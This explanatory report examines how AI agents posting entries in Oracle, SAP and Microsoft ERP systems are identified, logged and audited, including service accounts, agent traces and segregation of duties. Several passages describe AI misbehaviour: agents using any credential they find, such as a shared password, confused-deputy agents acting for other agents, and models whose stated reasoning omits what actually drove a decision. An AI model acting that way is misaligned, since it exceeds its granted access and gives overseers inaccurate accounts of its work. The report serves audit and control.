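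The name on an entry and the permissions used to post it can come from different accounts. A system could check a request against Holt's permissions and still record the agent as the creator. An auditor therefore has to find out which account supplied each, starting with how the agent's request reaches the ledger.

### How a token carries a user's name

Programs generally identify themselves to each other with access tokens. A token is a short piece of data that identifies the account behind a request, limits what the request may do and expires after a set time. The identity service, the system that checks logins, signs the token with a secret key so that the receiving program can detect a forgery.

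In a July 2026 post, Oracle traces a simple request through Fusion, its cloud suite for finance, purchasing and human resources. A manager named John Smith signs in and asks an agent for details of an employee who reports to him. The agent calls Fusion's personnel interface using Smith's login session. Fusion then checks Smith's roles itself, rather than relying on the agent, and returns the record only because the employee is in his part of the organization.

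The route is longer if the agent works through another program. In a separate guide, Oracle describes an agent that reaches Fusion through Oracle Integration Cloud, a product that passes data between business systems:

1. The employee signs in to Fusion and gives the agent a request.
2. AI Agent Studio, Oracle's tool for building and running agents, writes a statement containing the employee's user name and signs it with a private key. The identity service verifies the signature with a matching public certificate and issues an access token.
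3. The agent sends its request to Integration Cloud with the token attached.
4. Integration Cloud reads the user name in the token and uses a key of its own to obtain another token for Fusion in the same name.
5. Fusion validates that token, checks the employee's permissions, and carries out the request or refuses it.

Oracle tested this route with two users who asked the agent for the email address of worker number 7. The first had access to personnel records and got the address. The second, who worked in supply chain, could use the integration but not see personnel records, so Fusion refused the request with error 403, "Forbidden". The agent showed this user only a generic error message, though the tool call details contained the real reason.

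The test is good evidence that the user's permissions still apply along the whole route. But both users only read data, so we can't tell from the test what would appear under "created by" on a posted invoice.

The route also depends on keeping the private keys secret. The identity service accepts the user name in any correctly signed statement, so anyone who obtained the key could in principle request a token in a colleague's name. Oracle's sample command creates a certificate that is valid for 3,650 days, about ten years. An auditor who wants to rely on the names in the ledger should ask who can read these keys and how often the company replaces them.

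Software can also get a token for itself, through what is usually called the client credentials grant. It sends the identity service its client ID with a secret or a signature, and the service returns a token that identifies the software but no person. Oracle instructs the administrator to enable both this method and the signed statement on the same connection, so the fact that a connection can carry Holt's name doesn't prove that the agent used it that way.

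### The scheduled agent that posted as its builder

An agent that starts at 2 a.m. has no signed-in employee whose name could appear on the entries it posts. This problem became more pressing for Oracle's customers in early 2026 with release 26A. Oracle's *Workflow agents in AI Agent Studio* lists schedules and incoming emails as new ways to start an agent in that release.

*AI Agent Security and Access*, a thread on Oracle's customer forum, describes a problem one customer had run into by April. The customer's agent creates and updates transactions on a schedule, in the background, and the "created_by" field on those transactions showed the name of the user who had built the agent in AI Agent Studio. The customer wanted a neutral name there, so they set up a user called AI_AGENT and built the agent from that account.

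This workaround had a cost. Because AI_AGENT was now both the builder and the poster, it needed setup access, to configure agents, as well as transaction access, to create the entries. Oracle's access guide gives an idea of how much setup access that means. To build agents for purchasing, a user needs an administrator role and a management role for agents in that area, and needs a further role to put an agent on a schedule. Anyone who could log in as AI_AGENT could thus change the agent's instructions and also post transactions directly, all under a name that looks like a machine's. (Why auditors object to such combinations is a matter for the section on segregation of duties.)

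This is one customer's report, and a setting the customer overlooked could explain it. But Oracle's *Email Trigger in Workflow Agents* describes a very similar rule for agents that start when an email arrives. Under that rule, the agent works with the role security of the user who created the "Email Account", the stored connection to the mailbox. In Oracle's example, the agent creates a new supplier from a spreadsheet attached to an email. If Dietz had set up the mailbox connection, the agent would create suppliers with Dietz's permissions, regardless of who sent the email or built the agent.

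Oracle's statement about email covers permissions, not the "created_by" field, so it supports the customer's report but doesn't confirm it. It does add another person whose account an agent may use. At the manufacturer, where invoices arrive by email, that person could be an IT administrator who connected the mailbox once and has had nothing to do with the agent since.

#### Oracle's service accounts

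Oracle's July post describes a possible remedy. It separates the builder, who decides what an agent may use, from the execution identity, which determines whose permissions apply when the agent runs. A builder with an additional privilege can schedule a workflow agent to run under a service account. Oracle recommends separating the privileges for building agents, running them and using service accounts, which the customer had been unable to do in April.

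It is less clear whether this would have solved the customer's problem, because Oracle does not say in the post which name a scheduled run writes into "created_by". The set-up instructions in Oracle's *Triggers* cover the required permission, the timing and how to check that the schedule works, but include no step for choosing the account. Oracle's *How do I use AI Agent Studio?*, the guide for release 26B, defines the "User Name" available to a workflow as the ID of the authenticated user who started it. That definition fits Holt typing a request, but it's hard to apply to a run started by a timer. A customer can find out in an afternoon by scheduling an agent to create a test invoice under a service account and checking "created_by".

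Oracle already offers an explicit choice in a different product, AI Data Platform Workbench, where the "Run As" setting lets the creator of a data-processing job run it under their own identity or a service account. Oracle explains that a job relying on its creator's login session can work when the creator clicks "Run Now" and then fail every time the scheduler starts it after 24 hours. With a service account, the system authenticates each run using a private key kept in a protected store, even if nobody is signed in.

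Choosing the service account requires two separate grants. The person who configures the job needs permission to use the account's stored key, and the account needs its own permission for every resource the job touches, because it doesn't inherit that person's permissions. Afterwards, the list of runs shows the service account as the identity that executed the job.

If AI Agent Studio works the same way, Dietz could build the manufacturer's agent without the right to post invoices, and the account that posts them could lack the right to change the agent. The account would still belong to the agent alone only if the company gave it to no other program. If a company runs all its scheduled agents under one service account, their entries no longer carry the builder's name, but the agents share an account.

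### SAP's agent identities

SAP makes a broader claim than Oracle. In its compliance brief of June 17, 2026, it states that every Joule agent operates under its own identity, which SAP issues and manages centrally, and never under a generic or shared system account. The log that covers human users also covers agents, including their blocked actions. An agent acting for a user has a subset of that user's permissions, and the log records which user authorized it, within what scope, and what it did.

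If the software works that way, an auditor at the manufacturer would find the agent's identity on the invoice and could trace it to Holt. The auditor could also look up which permissions the agent had when it posted the invoice, because SAP says the authorization record captures them for each action.

Four weeks later, on July 16, two SAP product managers presented the identity software behind this to user groups. Their slides (SAP, 2026) describe part of it as still to come. According to the final summary, SAP Cloud Identity Services "will hold the Agent Identity" and will manage policies and issue tokens for agents. Other slides put this in the present tense. A slide on agent identity has a note that it "contains roadmap items", SAP's term for planned features.

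The slides are more informative than the brief about how the permissions are supposed to work. SAP plans three checks on an agent's request:

- **Access to the agent.** A gateway checks whether this person, or this other agent, may use the agent at all.
- **Scoped authorization.** When the agent calls a tool, the gateway allows only what the agent's permissions and the person's permissions have in common. The identity service writes that overlap into the token.
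- **Application authorization.** The SAP application applies its own detailed rules, such as which company's books the user may post to.

For example, the manufacturer's agent might have permission to post invoices for all five of the company's plants, and Holt for only one. When the agent works for Holt, it can post invoices only for her plant, where their permissions overlap. This mechanism would keep an agent within its user's authority, as the brief promises. On the slides, however, scoped authorization is the only check marked with an asterisk, which also marks the note about roadmap items. At least part of scoped authorization was probably not yet available in July.

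The brief and the slides may be compatible, since SAP could already be issuing identities to its agents by some other means and planning to move them to Cloud Identity Services. But SAP wrote the brief as a high-level summary for customers with compliance questions, and its identity specialists were more guarded in the slides a month later, so the slides are the better guide to what existed that summer. An auditor at an SAP customer should check entries that an agent has posted before relying on either document.

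Even when everything works as planned, SAP's promise about permissions covers only an agent that acts on behalf of a human user. The slides also provide for an agent that acts on its own. No user's permissions restrict such an agent, so whoever assigns its roles decides what it can do. The monthly close is a likely use for this kind of agent.

### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and the Finance ledger

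Microsoft manages agent identities in Entra, the service that handles logins for its business products. Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity, separate from those of human users and conventional software. According to Petri's *AI Agents vs. Identity*, new agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, receive one automatically. The agent authenticates with tokens instead of a password, and Entra logs its activity.

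That identity doesn't automatically become a user in the business software. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* announced a public preview of a way to link the two in Dataverse, the database behind Microsoft's Power Platform and its sales applications. An administrator creates an "agent user" in Dataverse, links it to the Entra identity and gives it a security role. Microsoft's example is a sales agent that researches prospects and updates their records. Administrators can then distinguish the agent's changes from those made by a salesperson or an ordinary integration. Microsoft intends the preview for evaluation and advises customers to start outside their live systems.

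The ledger is in Dynamics 365 Finance, which has its own users and roles. Microsoft's documentation for the interface that agents use to reach it refers to "agent identities" and allows for autonomous agents with no person in the conversation, but doesn't mention Entra Agent ID by name. An administrator can give such an identity the "System agent" role, which carries no permissions and only exempts the agent from needing a user license. Other roles determine what the agent can post. An auditor could use the list of accounts with the "System agent" role as a quick first inventory of agents, but it would miss any agent that runs under an employee's account.

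The list of permitted agent platforms in Dynamics 365 is less useful for this purpose because each entry is a platform's client ID. Ten agents built in Copilot Studio would all share one entry.

Microsoft's own agents in Dynamics 365, by contrast, currently rely on the permissions of whoever invokes them, according to *What to Know Before Deploying AI Agents in Dynamics 365* by Guthrie, a manager at the consulting firm Protiviti. Guthrie warns that an agent therefore inherits any excess permissions and conflicting duties the user has, and can act on them faster than the user would. Many companies tolerate some excess access because employees don't know about it or have no time to use it, but an agent that searches every available menu for a way to finish its task might well find it.

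An agent can thus have its own identity in Entra and still post an invoice as Holt, if it connects to Dynamics 365 Finance with her login. The Entra log would then contain the agent's name, and the ledger would contain Holt's. Both records would be correct, but an auditor who looked only at the ledger would not learn that an agent was involved.

### Why older integrations keep shared accounts

All three vendors recommend or promise separate identities, but companies already have many integrations that log in to the ERP system with a single stored account. Oracle encourages customers to offer such integrations to agents as tools, because they already support critical operations and the customer doesn't have to redesign them. However, this can leave the agent's identity off the entry. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has its own account but passes the approved invoice to a ten-year-old import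 program. The ERP system receives only the import program's login and writes SVC_AP on the entry.

To prevent this, the company has to pass the original identity through every program in between. For Oracle's Integration Cloud, this requires creating keys and certificates, registering an application with the identity service, and giving each user a role that lets them call the integration. If the two products use different identity domains (separate directories of users), each user also needs an account with the same user name in both. A finance department with several hundred employees could need months to set this up for one integration.

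Microsoft says its agent identities can't use Entra's sign-in pages, so they can't log in to a program through OpenID Connect or SAML, the two common standards for single sign-on. The agent has to use a web interface designed for software instead. If an older program doesn't have one, a stored account may be the only practical way for the agent to log in.

There is also little pressure to change. Microsoft's *Power Apps*, a notice to administrators about the Dataverse preview, asks them to review the accounts their applications use and to plan for agent identities, but requires no immediate action. Replacing an account that has run the payment interface for a decade is risky, because perhaps nobody knows every program that depends on it, and missing one could stop a payment run. Leaving the account alone causes no visible problem until somebody needs to know who posted an entry.

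The number of these accounts makes the work harder. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities in companies outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. That ratio comes from earlier work and includes every key and automated workflow, so the number of accounts that can post to a ledger is much smaller. But an auditor who asks for a list of non-human accounts should still expect a long one.

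SAP's *Technical User Shown in Change Audit* is a support note for SuccessFactors customers who find that an account called TECHNICAL_USER_IPS2BIZX_F6E079C0 has changed their data. A related note explains several other unfamiliar names. One belongs to integrations that SAP manages, and another, "autoprov", updates platform features to enable SAP's AI. SAP says these accounts don't alter any data, even though they appear in a report of changes. The notes concern personnel systems, not the ledger, but an auditor of the ledger would have the same difficulty, since a distinctive account name is of little use if the auditor can't find out what the account is for.

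An agent might also post under a shared account if it finds the password. One of SAP's July slides lists "use every credential they find" as a characteristic of agents. SAP offers no evidence for this on the slide, and it surely isn't true of every agent. But if the password for SVC_AP is in a configuration file that the agent can read, the company can't be certain that everything the agent posted is under the agent's name.

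### Who answers for the agent's entries

If the manufacturer gets all of this right, the invoice has AP_AGENT_01 in the "created by" field, so the auditor knows that the agent posted it and can look up its permissions. If a clerk had posted the invoice, the auditor would next ask why the clerk thought a promised delivery was good enough and whether a manager had agreed to that. An agent can't take responsibility for the answer, so the company has to name the person who does.

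Several people are candidates. Holt asked the agent to process the invoices but left the details to it. Dietz built the agent but doesn't decide the company's purchasing policy. The head of accounts payable may have written the procedure for partial deliveries, and an administrator gave the agent a role that can release blocks. Each could reasonably name one of the others instead.

Several agents may also share the work. If one interprets the supplier's email and another posts the invoice, the field would contain the name of the agent that posted, even though the other made the decision worth questioning. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that when agents pass tasks and credentials to each other, companies rarely assign responsibility explicitly, and that every such handover is a possible gap in accountability. Their paper proposes a framework for managing machine identities and doesn't measure how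 often such gaps occur, but the risk follows from the multi-agent design.

SAP's record of delegation is more helpful when someone asked for the work recently than when the agent follows a standing instruction, such as the daily reconciliation job in SAP's Tokyo demonstration. A year later, the record could still correctly identify the user who set up the job as the person who authorized each entry, even if that user had moved to another department and forgotten about it.

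Microsoft gives the most direct advice on this. It tells customers using its preview to document a business owner and a security owner for each agent, along with the agent's purpose and how they will retire it. The business owner is the natural person to answer for the agent's entries, provided they know they have that job and have the authority to change what the agent does. Customers also need to keep a dated history of owners, because an auditor who questions an invoice from January has to find the person who was responsible for the agent then, who may not be the current owner.

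## What do the logs record, and what do they leave out?

When an AI agent posts an invoice, it can leave five separate records: the accounting document, the history of changes to its fields, the security log, the interface log and the agent trace. Different programs write these records for different purposes, so an auditor usually has to combine several of them to find out what the agent did and why.

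Suppose the manufacturer runs S/4HANA, and its payables agent has its own account, AP_AGENT_01. If fewer goods arrived than were invoiced, SAP's standard invoice check still posts the invoice but blocks the payment. At 9:14 on Monday, March 9, 2026, the agent posts the supplier's invoice for $48,200. It then finds the email about the 100 missing parts and removes the payment block at 9:16.

### The accounting document and its change history

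The accounting document is the entry itself, with the amounts, dates, ledger accounts, supplier and the name of the user account that posted it. Its payment block field is now empty, but the field is also empty on every invoice that never had a block, so the document alone doesn't show that the agent removed one.

SAP keeps that information in change documents. According to SAP, each document's header identifies the changed object by a key, such as a purchase order number, and its items give the old and new value of each changed field. For this invoice, the change document should show that AP_AGENT_01 changed the payment block from "R" (SAP's code for a block set by the invoice check) to blank at 9:16.

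SAP logs only the fields that its data dictionary flags as relevant. The system also writes the change document separately from the change to the database, so a program can make the change without logging it properly. SAP's support note *Important field not in change history PO* describes significant changes to purchase orders that don't appear in the history. Another SAP note gives the example of a setting that determines whether a goods receipt affects the value of stock in the accounts.

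A third note, SAP's *Change logs for BAPI*, is even closer to the manufacturer's case. It describes customers who change a payment block through an interface function, which is SAP code that other programs can call. When they open the document's change history, they get the message "No changes selected". Agents often work through such functions instead of the screens that clerks use. If the manufacturer's agent had this problem, the invoice would look as if nobody had ever blocked it. The note doesn't cover how common the problem is, but a company can test for it by letting its agent release a blocked test invoice and then looking for the change document.

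### The Security Audit Log

SAP designed its Security Audit Log for auditors who need a detailed view of system activity (Boch, *Security Audit Log*, 2025). It can record logins, the programs that users start, calls from other software and changes to user accounts. Buchholz, an SAP product expert, has published a guide to its events and file format. Each entry has a date, time, user name, transaction and program, followed by 64 characters of text that vary with the event, but it has no field for an invoice number.

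Whether SAP's Security Audit Log is on depends on the system. According to SAP (2020), the log has been switched on automatically in new installations, system copies and conversions since S/4HANA 1909 (September 2019). In the public-cloud edition, SAP keeps it on and customers can't change its settings. On older systems, according to SAP's *Preparing the Security Audit Log*, an administrator had to set several parameters, define filters and restart the server. SAP's list of automatic cases doesn't include ordinary upgrades, so a company that has upgraded an old system should check that the log is on.

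Even an active log may not contain the agent's release of the block. Buchholz recommends recording every critical event for all users, but SAP classifies a call from another program as critical only if it fails. Successful calls can take up more than 70% of the log's space, so Buchholz suggests recording them only briefly, for selected users, to diagnose connection problems. These settings are reasonable for finding intruders, because the log would show the agent trying to do something its role forbids. But it would not show the release at 9:16, which worries the manufacturer's auditor even though the agent's role allowed it.

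A company that runs its own system can make an exception for the agent, because the log's filters can select by user. Buchholz advises recording everything that support and emergency accounts do. A similar filter for AP_AGENT_01 would record its successful calls, which would use more disk space but wouldn't slow the system. If the agent ran under Karen Holt's account, a filter for that account would also record Holt's own work. Buchholz cautions German companies to clear some kinds of logging with their data protection officers first.

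The company has to switch on the log before an incident happens. Boch describes a company where attackers had been exploiting an SAP system for at least a year. The investigators couldn't establish whether the attackers had also reached its other SAP systems, partly because logging was switched off there. Likewise, an auditor who switches on the log after finding a suspicious payment won't learn from it how that payment happened.

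### The interface log and the agent trace

An agent's request usually passes through a gateway or an integration program before it reaches the ERP system. The interface log can record that a request to release a block arrived at 9:16, which system sent it and whether it succeeded. Such logs generally leave out the full message at normal settings.

SAP's gateway for agents is a check between an agent and its tools, and SAP's *Agent Identity* gives its release date as the second half of 2026. Every tool call would have to pass through the gateway, so it would be a good place to log everything the agent attempts.

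The agent trace records an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and stated reasons during a run. The orchestration layer, the software that passes tasks and data between agents and systems, usually writes it. The trace is the only one of the five records that can link the release of the block to the supplier's email.

But the trace may not contain the email. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many software companies use for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development, tells software makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the data an agent sends to a tool and the result it gets back is also optional. With the default settings, the manufacturer's trace might show that the agent called a tool named "search_mailbox" at 9:15 and "release_block" at 9:16,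 along with the model's name and the amount of text it processed. An auditor could guess that an email was involved but couldn't tell which one.

The standard also describes a better arrangement for live systems that handle sensitive data, in which the company stores the content elsewhere under separate access controls and puts a reference to it in the trace. The manufacturer could then keep the supplier's email for several years and let only a few people read it.

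SAP's *Agent Behavior Mining* describes a plan to collect OpenTelemetry traces from agents and analyse them in Signavio, SAP's process analysis software. Customers would switch this on separately for each type of agent. The plan covers only agents built with Joule Studio 2.0, which was not yet generally available when SAP wrote the page. SAP describes support for agents from outside its own products as a future direction. It describes combining traces with ordinary process records as the next step, so customers cannot yet use this product to connect a trace with an invoice.

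### Reconstructing the release

If the manufacturer had switched on everything it needed, an auditor could piece together the morning of March 9 as follows.

| What the auditor wants to know | Where to look | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent post? | Accounting document | An invoice for $48,200, posted by AP_AGENT_01 |
| Had the parts arrived? | Goods receipt in the ERP system | 3,900 of 4,000 units |
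| Did anyone remove a block? | Change documents | AP_AGENT_01 cleared the payment block at 9:16 |
| How did the request arrive? | Interface log, or the Security Audit Log if it includes successful calls | A successful call from the agent's platform at 9:16 |
| What had the agent read? | Agent trace, if it includes tool results | An email promising the last 100 units the next day |

Without the last row, the auditor could still show that the agent released the invoice while 100 units were missing. That is enough to report a breach of a policy of paying only for goods received, but to fix the problem, the company would need to know why the agent released the invoice. If the agent relied on the email, the company might need to restrict its access to the mailbox. If it misread the receipt, the company might need to improve its data. If it followed an instruction added by Paul Dietz, who built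 it, the company might need to control changes to its instructions.

The auditor could find the email in the mailbox. But that alone wouldn't prove that the agent had opened it, and there may be other messages about the same order.

### When the records don't match up

#### Identifiers and clocks

The accounting document and its change documents are easy to connect because both contain the document number. A trace has its own identifiers for the conversation and each tool call. It includes the invoice number only if the company records the optional tool data or adds the number itself. Otherwise, the auditor has to match the trace to the accounting document by account name and time.

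Matching releases to tool calls by timestamp works badly for a busy agent. If AP_AGENT_01 releases one block every minute, and the ERP system's clock may be up to two minutes ahead of or behind the agent platform's, five different releases could correspond to the same tool call.

Time zones can cause larger errors. Traces often use Coordinated Universal Time, while an ERP system may use local time. The agent released the block on March 9, the day after American clocks went forward, so an auditor who applied the previous week's time difference would search the wrong hour.

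A shared identifier solves both problems. Tahseen's *Observability in the Oracle Agentic Enterprise* describes how Oracle's integration software lets a company attach a business identifier, such as an invoice number, to each run. Support staff can then search for invoice 104783 instead of "integration instance 184726".

SAP customers can build something similar by defining their own events in the Security Audit Log, as Buchholz explains. Each time the agent released a block, the manufacturer's interface program could write an event containing the invoice number and the trace's conversation number. The sample conversation number in the OpenTelemetry standard is 29 characters long, so both numbers would fit in the 64 characters available. It's safer for the interface program to write the event than for the agent to do it, because a language model might copy a number wrongly or skip the step.

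#### Retention periods

The accounting document and its change documents normally stay in the system for years, until the company archives them. Many of the other records disappear within weeks.

In SAP's private cloud, Security Audit Log files are usually visible in the customer's system for only about two days, according to SAP's *Audit log retention in Private Cloud Services*. An auditor of such a system should ask SAP early whether it keeps older files elsewhere and for how long. Michael Management's *Payload trace lifetime* reproduces a system message with the limits for SAP Gateway's payload traces, which contain the data sent in a call. DataRobot's *Configure OTel retention* gives the retention periods for a company that hosts AI agents for its customers. The table applies these and other default periods to the manufacturer's invoice.

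| Record | Default period | Expires for March 9 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload traces in SAP Gateway | 14 days (maximum 365) | March 23 | Michael Management |
| Message logs in SAP Cloud Integration | 30 days (longer on request) | April 8 | SAP |
| Agent traces held by DataRobot | 30 days for standard customers, 14 for trials | April 8 | DataRobot |
| Audit log of SAP's cloud platform | 90 days | June 7 | SAPinsider |

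If the last 100 parts never came, the $1,200 would still be in the clearing account at the end of March. An accountant reviewing old balances might ask about it in the second week of April, just after the 30-day records had expired. An internal auditor who picked the invoice for testing in October would find none of the records listed in the table unless the company had extended the retention periods or copied the data.

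The current retention setting can be misleading. SAP describes a case in which a technical problem led to a customer's Cloud Integration logs being kept for less time, for example 10 days instead of 30. The period did not automatically return to 30 days after the problem ended. An auditor should therefore confirm that the old logs exist rather than rely on the period stated in a policy.

Auditors already have this problem with ordinary automation. In S/4HANA's public-cloud edition, a scheduled job can post accruals, and the system deletes the job's log after 14 days. SAP wrote a support note for customers who can see the accruals in the ledger but can't find a record of the job that posted them. In another note, SAP says customers can't extend the retention of such logs, even though some want them for an audit trail. A note on Cloud ALM, SAP's monitoring product, lists "Auditors are not satisfied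 with the 14 days of logs" among the reasons customers consult it (SAP).

#### Traces held by another vendor

A company that uses an outside vendor's agent may not hold the agent's trace. It then depends on what the vendor records, how long the vendor keeps it, and who the vendor allows to see it. UiPath's *Automation Cloud admin guide*, from March 2026, describes a feature that exports agent traces to a monitoring platform of the customer's choice. The feature was still in preview, and an administrator had to configure it.

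The manufacturer should arrange such an export before the agent goes live. If the manufacturer changed vendors in the summer and closed its old account, it could lose every trace from the spring, while the invoices would remain in its ledger. The export should include the identifiers, because traces without invoice numbers would be nearly useless for testing a particular entry.

### Changes made days earlier

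An agent can follow its rules and still post a wrong entry because someone changed a rule. In an example from an article published by ASUG, an association of SAP users, an agent creates a purchase order at an odd price. The trace shows what the agent did, and the system's change history shows that an incorrect pricing rule had gone live two days earlier through the company's normal release process. An experienced buyer might have noticed the price after a few orders, but an agent could process hundreds before anyone looked. Rev-Trac, which sells software for tracking such changes, sponsored the article, but an auditor would need both records whichever product the company used.

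The same problem could affect the manufacturer's invoice. Suppose somebody raises the tolerance for quantity differences from 2% to 3% on Friday, March 6, and restores it on Tuesday. The invoice passes on Monday, although its quantity is 2.6% above the quantity received. The ERP system sets no block, the agent has no reason to open the mailbox, and the trace shows an ordinary successful match. An auditor who checks the invoice against the current 2% tolerance will see that something is wrong, but can find the cause only in the setting's change history.

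SAP logs changes to such settings separately from changes to invoices. In the public-cloud edition, logging is always on for certain settings tables. Companies that run their own systems should check that their logging covers the tolerance table.

A change to the agent's instructions is harder to trace, because the instructions may be in a document outside the ERP system. If Dietz had added a sentence on Friday telling the agent to accept delivery dates that a supplier confirms in writing, the ERP system's change history wouldn't contain it. A full trace would include the instructions as they stood on Monday, but not who changed them or who approved the change. The company needs dated versions of the instructions to establish that.

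The model may also have changed. The software might request it by a general name that the vendor points to a newer version from time to time. The OpenTelemetry standard has one field for the model requested and another for the model that responded. If two similar invoices were treated differently a week apart, the second field could show the auditor whether the same model handled both.

### Is the agent's stated reason evidence?

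Even a complete trace may not give the auditor a full explanation of the agent's decision. A line such as "Supplier confirms the remaining units arrive tomorrow, so the block can be released" is text that the model generated, and it may omit something that influenced the decision.

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that two leading models mentioned the hint well under half the time in 2025 tests. In Young's own tests of 12 freely downloadable models, the rate ranged from about 40% to 90%. These models also mentioned the hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, so a trace that keeps only the final answer is probably less informative.

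Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to an agent's work. They gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or through a tool, for example as an email. When the models tailored their answers to those preferences, all 15 were less likely to record that decision if the information came through a tool.

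These experiments used exam questions and matters of opinion, so an auditor can't use their percentages to estimate how often a payables agent misreports its reasons. Still, the second result is a bad sign for finance departments, because an agent that processes invoices gets most of its information through tools.

The auditor should treat the agent's stated reason like an employee's answer in an interview, as a lead that needs support from other evidence. Tahseen similarly recommends keeping evidence of what an agent did, but not relying on the model's hidden reasoning as an audit record.

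### What an auditor can check independently

The other parts of the trace are easier to verify, because other systems hold their own records of the same events.

- **Inputs.** The auditor can get the supplier's email from the mail server and compare its text and arrival time with the copy in the trace. For the order and the goods receipt, the auditor needs the values as they stood at 9:16, since the warehouse may have corrected them later.
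- **Tool calls.** The ERP system's change documents should show the same release at the same time, and the interface log should show the call, if it still exists.
- **Outputs.** The auditor can compare the entry that the agent prepared with the accounting document in the ledger.

These checks are stronger if the people who run the agent can't edit the other records. Dietz might be able to delete a run from the agent's monitoring tool, but he shouldn't be able to delete a change document. SAP also offers an integrity-protected format for the Security Audit Log, which helps reveal tampering.

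An auditor who starts from the traces can't find a block removal that has no trace. If the company has confirmed that the system records block removals in change documents, it's better to use those documents to list every block that AP_AGENT_01 removed, and then look for the trace of each removal.

If all the records agree, the auditor can show that the agent retrieved the email at 9:15 and released the block a minute later. The email was probably the reason, but the timing doesn't prove it, because the agent may also have had an instruction to clear the queue before noon. The auditor can report the breach without knowing why the agent released the payment, because company policy was to pay only for goods received, and the goods receipt shows that 100 units were missing at the time.

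## How can agents with approved access combine duties that should be kept apart?

A company that divides purchasing among several agents, each with limited permissions, can lose the protection of segregation of duties without breaking any access rules. This happens when one agent or person decides what all the other agents do.

### The conflict table

Companies usually keep a table of permissions that nobody should hold at the same time. Deloitte's *Segregation of duties in ERP systems* gives the classic example of an accounts assistant who can both change supplier details and make payments. Oracle lists similar pairs for companies that use agents.

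| Permission | Conflicting permission | What someone with both could do |
|---|---|---|
| Create a supplier | Approve payments | Invent a supplier and pay it |
| Create an expense claim | Approve reimbursement | Claim for a trip they never took |
| Start a payroll adjustment | Give final payroll approval | Raise their own pay |

Software checks every account's permissions against the table and lists the accounts that hold a forbidden pair. The company then removes one of the two permissions or, if it has too few staff to separate the work, adds another control, such as an independent review of payments.

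The test works well when one account holds both permissions. If the table covered set-up rights, it would have flagged the AI_AGENT account described on Oracle's forum, which could both configure agents and create transactions. But BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* points out that these reviews often covered only one ERP system, and that a user with no conflict in any single system may still influence several stages of a process that spans many.

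### A chain of agents that passes the test

Suppose the manufacturer lets agent A create suppliers and agent B approve payments. An orchestrator, a third agent that divides up the work, sends instructions to both. No single account should have both permissions, and the usual test checks whether any does.

| Actor | Permissions | Contains the forbidden pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | {create supplier} | No |
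| Agent B | {approve payment} | No |
| Orchestrator | { } | No |
| Orchestrator plus the agents it directs | {create supplier, approve payment} | Yes |

Each of the three accounts passes a segregation-of-duties test on its own, but the orchestrator can tell one agent to create a new supplier and the other to pay it. To find the conflict, the auditor has to test the orchestrator's permissions combined with those of every agent that acts on its instructions.

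Auditors don't normally count clerks' permissions as belonging to the manager who directs them, because a clerk can refuse, or at least ask who the new supplier is. This protection is far from perfect. A manager at an Amazon warehouse in Georgia had subordinates who didn't know about her fraud enter fake suppliers in the system. She then approved the suppliers and their invoices, and Amazon paid out about $9.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, in *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years*. A conflict table could have caught this case, because the manager could approve both suppliers and invoices, but having other people enter the suppliers gave Amazon no protection.

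Agents are probably even less likely than clerks to object. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the "confused deputy", an agent that carries out a task for another agent that lacks permission to do it. The paper says language models are especially prone to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. KPMG adds that an agent may rely on another's flawed output because checking that output isn't part of its task.

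Reid and colleagues propose checking authorization again at every sensitive step and passing on less authority at each handover. For example, before agent B approved a payment, the ERP system would check that a named manager had approved the supplier. It would not accept the orchestrator's statement that someone had approved the supplier.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, check whether a design separates duties by finding the smallest groups of participants that can bring about each outcome, such as a payment reaching a client. If a bank's case handler can pay clients alone, the smallest group has one member, but if a separate reviewer has to approve each payment, it has two. In the first case, adding a second case handler with the same powers doesn't increase separation, because it only creates another group of one. The same would be true if the manufacturer added a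 second payables agent to clear a backlog.

However, their method counts every participant that has its own permissions and is necessary for the outcome. Agents A and B would therefore count as two, even if both always did what the orchestrator told them. An auditor who uses the method on agents should count only participants that would refuse an improper request.

### PwC's example of 87 commissions

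*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), published by the accounting firm PwC, gives a longer example involving four vendors' systems. A global technology company uses an agent in Salesforce, its sales software, to prepare quotes and close deals. A closed deal prompts an Oracle agent to post the revenue. An SAP agent buys any outside services needed to fulfil the contract, and a Workday agent updates the salesperson's commission. Each agent has only the permissions it needs and passes every access review.

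After nine months, someone analyses margins by hand and finds 87 deals where the commission was more than the company earned. PwC names no company and cites no records, so the story is best read as an illustration.

Suppose a deal brings in $100,000 and the company's own costs are $70,000, so the margin looks like $30,000. The commission is $12,000. The SAP agent then buys $20,000 of installation work from a contractor, which reduces the margin before commission to $10,000. After paying the commission, the company has lost $2,000 on the deal, although each of the four agents did its job.

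PwC's description of this as a segregation-of-duties conflict that existed only between the systems is doubtful, because combining revenue posting, service purchasing and commission payment does not let anyone steal or hide something. The company did not compare the commission with the final margin, a mistake four human departments could also have made. Holding back each commission until the contractor's costs were known would have prevented the loss without changing any agent's permissions.

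The example still shows why such a gap could last longer with agents. Microsoft (2026) notes that agents chain actions across systems without any one person approving each step. A sales manager who had to approve commissions might have noticed an unprofitable deal by the third or fourth case.

### Do agents that share a model check each other?

KPMG argues that when two agents use the same model, having one check the other's work to restore the separation is a weaker control than it appears. A single flaw in the model can affect every agent that uses it, whereas people on a team have different perspectives and so catch some of each other's mistakes.

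*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were biased towards accepting wrong answers when they checked their own work or that of a model from the same family. The more similar the two models' answers were, the more often the checker accepted a wrong one.

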